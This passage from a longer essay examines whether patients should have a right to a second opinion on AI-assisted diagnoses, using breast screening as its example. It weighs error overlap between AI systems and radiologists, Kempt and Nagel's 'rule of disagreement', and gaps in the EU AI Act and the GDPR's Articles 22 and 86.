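The researchers also compared their results with those for other systems used on Norwegian screening data, using the AUC. This is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Four systems had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928. As in the invented example, similar scores don't show how many errors the systems share. To find out, a hospital would have to run two systems on the same past cases and count the cancers that both missed.

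AI and radiologists seem to miss partly different cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) examined 46 cancers that emerged after a negative screening with three-dimensional mammograms. AI had marked the right place in 16 of them and only a wrong place in 11. Radiologists who looked back at the images classified 19 of the 46 as true negatives, meaning they could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight.

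Those 19 cases show a limit of any second reading. If an image contains no visible trace of a tumour, two readers using entirely different methods can both miss it. An ultrasound or a new physical examination may provide a more independent opinion than another program analysing the same image.

Independence also depends on how the clinic uses the system. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and AI served as a third reader. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This method found more cancers than conventional reading. It fits Ploug and Holm's definition of a second opinion much better than the Swedish trial's method, because in that trial AI also helped the radiologists with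 their own readings.

### Who settles a disagreement

Kempt and Nagel doubt that AI can give a real second opinion, which they think of as an exchange between equals. Two physicians who disagree can give each other reasons until one changes her mind or both see that they need more tests. An AI system can't offer reasons or respond to a physician's, so when it disagrees with her, she must either accept its diagnosis without being able to justify it or reject it without being able to show that it's wrong. They compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with her and then dies before she can talk to him. She shouldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer defend it or take responsibility for it.

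Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement". The physician makes her own diagnosis first, and the AI then checks it. If they agree, she may proceed. If they disagree, another physician must give an opinion. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel concede that a physician might look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest software that responds only to the physician's diagnosis, and they also appeal to professional ethics.

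Unlike Ploug and Holm's right, the rule would help the woman with the clear mammogram even if she suspects nothing, because a disagreement between the physician and the AI triggers it. It should also slow deskilling, since physicians must keep diagnosing for themselves. However, it gives her no way to demand a human check when the physician and the AI agree. If a radiologist misses 10 of 100 cancers and the AI repeats six of those misses, the rule brings in a second physician for four of the women, and the other six go home falsely reassured by both the radiologist and the AI.

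Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, also criticise the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient, who is afraid of bleeding again. Waiting for a second physician could delay urgent treatment, and that physician might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues would rather have the first physician take the disagreement as a reason to reconsider, perhaps settling on a shorter course of treatment.

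When two opinions conflict, compromise can settle some treatment decisions but not whether a woman has cancer. For a disagreement about diagnosis, the clinic needs a procedure, particularly if both opinions come from AI systems that can't give reasons for their conclusions. Ploug and Holm don't say who should decide. A majority vote among three systems is unreliable if two of them tend to miss the same things.

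Recalling every woman whom either system flags would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. At the rates in the Swedish trial, 100 cancers would occur among roughly 12,500 women. Suppose a second system reads all their mammograms, with a specificity of 98.5% and errors independent of the first system's. It would find about nine of the 10 cancers missed in the invented example and cause about 180 new false alarms. A consensus conference could dismiss many of those before anyone wrote to the women. That seems the best procedure for screening, but it returns the final decision to radiologists, who need to have kept the skills to make it.

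### What the right would cost

Of the five claims, Ploug and Holm give the least defence of the claim that there are no compelling reasons against the right. They acknowledge that second opinions would burden staff and could force hard choices about priorities. They say the duty should fall mainly on the health system, and they leave the details open. An insurer or public payer that funds only some second opinions would need criteria, such as how much the decision matters and how likely the AI system is to be wrong. Where patients can already get a physician's second opinion free or cheaply, Ploug and Holm would extend this to suitable AI opinions.

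More readings can also lead to more biopsies and to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the Swedish trial didn't measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody can yet say how much patients gain from the extra detection.

In the same trial, AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A clinic could use part of the time saved to offer patients a second opinion from a human reader without hiring anyone. If it cut radiologists' posts instead, it might soon be able to provide only an AI second opinion.

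## Regulation by risk and the case for individual rights

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. For "high-risk" systems, it imposes strict duties on the companies that develop them and the organisations that use them, such as hospitals. It places few requirements on most other systems.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I lists older EU laws on product safety, including those on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if an outside body has to check the product before it goes on sale. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because of Annex I. Which annex makes a system high-risk largely determines whether a patient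 has a right to an explanation.

The developer of a high-risk mammogram system must manage its risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, document how it works, make it accurate enough for its purpose and design it so that people can oversee it. The clinic must follow the developer's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight and watch for problems. These duties benefit the patient but don't entitle her to ask for anything. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* (2024) concludes that the Act emphasises obligations over new rights.

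Ploug and Holm wrote about the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the proposal's basic design but adds rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and two rights for individuals. Anyone may complain to the authorities about a breach, and some people may demand an explanation of a decision that affects them. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right to an explanation, as it recalls in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

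### Duties that do not apply yet

The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices were due to start in August 2027, but the EU has postponed them by a year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The postponement is part of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had argued for more time because the technical standards describing how companies can comply were late.

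The duties may also change before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the medical device laws, which might free most AI devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). The proposal would move the device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where those requirements don't apply directly. Some members of the European Parliament tried to make the same change through the omnibus. Health Action International, a non-profit organisation, objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful duties that go with it.

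The industry wanted a single set of rules under device law, but in May 2026 negotiators kept medical devices under the Act. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, said this was not the outcome it had sought. However, the revision of the device laws is still going through Parliament, which was due to vote on it in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular duties that device law already covers, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

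Until 2028, a mammogram system in an EU clinic is mainly subject to device law. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who complains that this law covers the manufacturer but not health professionals, and that the AI Act creates no duties towards the patients affected. Ploug and Holm argued that strict rules protect individuals too little, and patients currently lack the full protection of even those rules.

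### Four arguments against relying on risk rules alone

Ploug and Holm think risk regulation is necessary because it relieves individuals of some of the burden of protecting themselves and can take account of society's wider interests. But they claim that some of a patient's interests can be protected only at the point where she deals with the health service, and they give four arguments for this.

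Most importantly, risk rules don't let people protect themselves. A regulator can ban an AI system, which deprives patients of its benefits, or restrict it, which always leaves some risk. The regulator sees that risk only as a rate across a population. It can't deal with the risk to an individual patient at a given appointment, but she could if she had a right to a second opinion.

This argument is convincing where the patient knows something that the regulator doesn't. Suppose the woman with the clear mammogram finds a lump two weeks later. A second opinion can take the lump into account, which no approval process could have done. But a regulator can find faults that no single patient could discover by herself. With results from 100,000 women, for example, it can discover that a system misses more cancers in dense breast tissue. So the argument supports adding rights to risk-based rules,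 which is all that Ploug and Holm ask for.

They also argue that a regulator cannot foresee how AI will change the people who use it. A developer can measure a system's accuracy before selling it, but cannot measure how radiologists will read images after working with it and several other systems for five years. Automation bias and deskilling may vary from clinic to clinic. A right to a second opinion would give patients ongoing protection, however these effects turn out.

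Deskilling falls into a gap in the law because it isn't a defect in any one product. The Act requires developers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, but a radiologist who slowly gets worse at spotting tumours without AI is unlikely to show up as an incident. A second opinion can help, but only if the person giving it hasn't lost the same skills.

A health service could address the problem more directly by having its radiologists read a sample of old images without AI each year and comparing their scores over time. This population-level safeguard could reveal the decline before any patient had reason to complain. The argument therefore shows that checks before sale are not enough, but not that later checks on whole clinics would fail.

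The argument about adjustment is weaker. Suppose strict rules make AI systems too expensive, and the regulator lowers the required accuracy. Ploug and Holm say the effect on any individual would be hard to predict. With a right to a second opinion, by contrast, lawmakers start by protecting the individual. If physicians' opinions cost too much, lawmakers can offer an AI opinion instead, and the consequences for patients will be evident.

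A change in a patient's rights would make clear what she is entitled to, but not how her health will be affected. If the regulator lets the share of cancers that a system misses rise from 10% to 15%, we can expect five more missed cancers in every 100, but we can't say whose. If lawmakers replace the right to a physician's second opinion with a right to an AI's, we know what each woman may request, but not how many missed cancers the second system will catch, because that depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. Neither change has predictable results for a particular woman's health.

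The last argument is that risk regulation is paternalistic, since officials decide which risks are acceptable and patients have no say. Ploug and Holm accept that some paternalism is inevitable, but they object here because there is a way to give individuals more control.

"Paternalistic" is a slightly odd word for rules that mostly restrict companies. A patient can't inspect a system's training data, and she may be glad that somebody else has to. But officials also choose on her behalf between fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms. A second opinion would give her some control either way, because she could ask for another reading after a reassuring letter or before agreeing to a biopsy.

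### Whether patients' preferences differ

The argument from paternalism matters most if patients want different things, because a general rule can satisfy patients who all want the same thing.

Ploug and Holm, with Anna Sundby and Thomas Moeslund, published *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in 2021. They surveyed just over a thousand Danish adults from a sample meant to represent the population. In this conjoint study, participants chose repeatedly between invented options that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered.

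The features included the system's accuracy, how well someone could explain its decision, who was responsible for the final decision, whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination, and how serious the disease was. Having a physician responsible for the final decision carried nearly half the total weight, explanation a little over a quarter, and testing for discrimination about 15%. Age, gender and education made little difference to most people's choices. In 2023 Holm and Ploug published another survey in PLOS ONE, on preferences for AI features in eight kinds of decision.

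The Danish result doesn't clearly support individual rights. If most people want a physician to take responsibility and want systems tested for discrimination, the law can require both for everyone. But averages can hide disagreement. If half the respondents cared only about responsibility and the other half only about explanation, the average would be the same as if everyone gave the two equal weight.

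The small British pilot survey also suggests that people disagree, since a sizeable minority of respondents didn't rate being able to reject AI as important. But neither survey measured how much risk people would accept for themselves or how many would ask for a second opinion. Differences between people on these two points matter most for the argument, and they are still largely assumed.

### Who would use the rights

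Unlike risk rules, individual rights require the patient to act. She must know that the right exists, suspect that something is wrong, and make a request at a time when she may be ill or frightened. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* warns that formal rights don't necessarily protect anyone, since a clinic can disclose its use of AI without the patient understanding what that means.

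The result could be unfair as well as ineffective. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women. Among 2,000 who are well informed, one in ten asks for a second opinion, and among the other 8,000, one in a hundred does. The smaller group gets 200 second opinions and the larger group gets 80. If the system is also less accurate for the larger group, because its training data contained few women like them, most second opinions go to the women who need them less.

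This is a serious objection to relying on rights alone. Ploug and Holm also reject that approach, and their point that risk rules spare people some of the work of protecting themselves in effect answers the objection. Better design would also help. The clinic could print a box to tick on the results letter, or automatically give a second reading to every woman for whom there is little evidence of the system's accuracy. The automatic reading would work even for someone who had never heard of the right.

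Rights can also help people who never use them. One person's complaint may lead to a court ruling that changes how companies treat everyone. The most important European ruling on automated decisions began with a complaint from someone who had been refused a loan.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. At first sight, the right does not apply if a human is involved at all. A clinic could then avoid Article 22 by having a radiologist approve each result.

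SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. Banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores.

Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, applies the ruling to medicine in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*. Diagnostic systems also produce scores that somebody else acts on, and a diagnosis can affect a person's life as much as a loan decision. If the system sends out the results letter without a radiologist, Article 22 probably applies. If a radiologist makes the decision with the system's advice, whether the article applies depends on whether her involvement is meaningful. European data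 protection authorities count involvement as meaningful only if the person is competent to judge the case and able to change the outcome. Van Kolfschooten thinks automation bias may sometimes make a clinician's involvement too slight to count, but she considers the question unresolved and expects courts will have to settle it case by case.

In breast screening, a court would find it hard to tell whether a radiologist relies on an AI system. When banks refused loans after poor SCHUFA credit scores, the refusals were good evidence that they relied on the scores. But about 99 in 100 women who attend screening have no cancer, so a radiologist who ignored the system would still agree with an accurate one nearly every time. The court would need to know what she does when the system is wrong.

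Even where Article 22 applies, an organisation may make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for health data, where the clinic needs explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Van Kolfschooten points out that consent under the GDPR, unlike consent to treatment, doesn't require anyone to offer an alternative. A patient might therefore have to choose between agreeing to the AI and going without care.

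A patient who has consented to an automated decision may still ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. This is the closest EU law comes to the right to a second opinion that Ploug and Holm want. An independent second opinion requires someone who has not been influenced by the first result, but the person who intervenes will probably already know what the system decided, and may work for the organisation that used it.

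The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a cheap mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The same reasoning would help a patient after a fully automated diagnosis, although the clinic may be able to tell her little about why an opaque system reached its result.

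### Article 86 and the missing right to a second opinion

Article 86 of the AI Act looks better suited to patients because it doesn't require a decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

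But Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation only for systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk because of Annex I, so the woman whose cancer was missed on her mammogram can't use this right. Annex III does include emergency triage systems, which decide how urgently patients need care, so a patient whom software sends to the back of the queue in an emergency department may be entitled to an explanation.

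Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, interprets this to mean that Article 86 fills gaps left by the GDPR. But it doesn't fill the gap for most patients with an AI-assisted diagnosis. The GDPR may not apply because a physician took part, and Article 86 doesn't apply because the system is a medical device. A borrower whose bank consulted an AI credit score is in a better position than either kind of screening patient.

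Neither law gives anyone a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis. Some countries grant second opinions on other grounds. German public health insurance, for example, must pay for one before certain planned operations, whether or not AI helped to recommend the operation. A woman with a clear mammogram would not qualify, because she has no operation planned. The German rule still shows that a legislature can create a positive right to a second opinion and limit the cost by listing the situations in which it applies.

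### Two proposals for patients' rights

Ploug and Holm returned to the subject in a 2025 commentary with Rikke Frank Jørgensen, Hanne Marie Motzfeldt and Naomi Ploug. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they criticise the AI Act for overlooking patients' individual preferences, the long-term effects of AI on the health system, and patients' lack of power in the regulatory process. The last point goes further than the 2023 complaint about paternalism, because a second opinion gives a patient some control over her own case but no influence over the rules.

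The commentary's list includes the rights to consent to AI, to refuse diagnosis from publicly available data, to receive an explanation and to obtain a second opinion. It omits the right, which Ploug and Holm defended in 2023, to be offered an AI diagnosis that no physician can explain. The general right to refuse AI now appears as a right to withhold or withdraw consent. This is easier to fit into existing medical law, but it leaves open whether a patient who withdraws consent can insist on a diagnosis by a physician.

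*Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) proposes a broader catalogue that restates established rights, such as privacy and informed consent, and adds five new ones: access to new healthcare technologies, mental privacy, digital health literacy, meaningful human contact, and freedom from automated medical decision-making. The new rights do not include a second opinion, but the right to human contact covers something that a second opinion from another AI would not provide. The right to new technologies resembles Ploug and Holm's right to be offered an AI diagnosis, and the right to digital health literacy addresses part of the worry that only well-informed patients will benefit.

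She would eventually like an EU regulation, which would bind every member state directly. Because of the political climate, she suggests starting with a recommendation from the Council, where the member states' governments meet. It would not be binding, but courts could use it to interpret existing rights. The EU's limited powers over health care are one obstacle to anything stronger. It regulates medical AI mainly as a product sold across borders, while each country is responsible for how it organises and pays for treatment.

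This division of powers may make a right to a second opinion easier to introduce than it appears. Van Kolfschooten notes that a country generally can't add its own requirements for AI products that already meet the Act's standards. But a duty on hospitals to arrange a second opinion would regulate health care rather than the product, so a country such as Denmark could probably create one for its own patients without new EU legislation.
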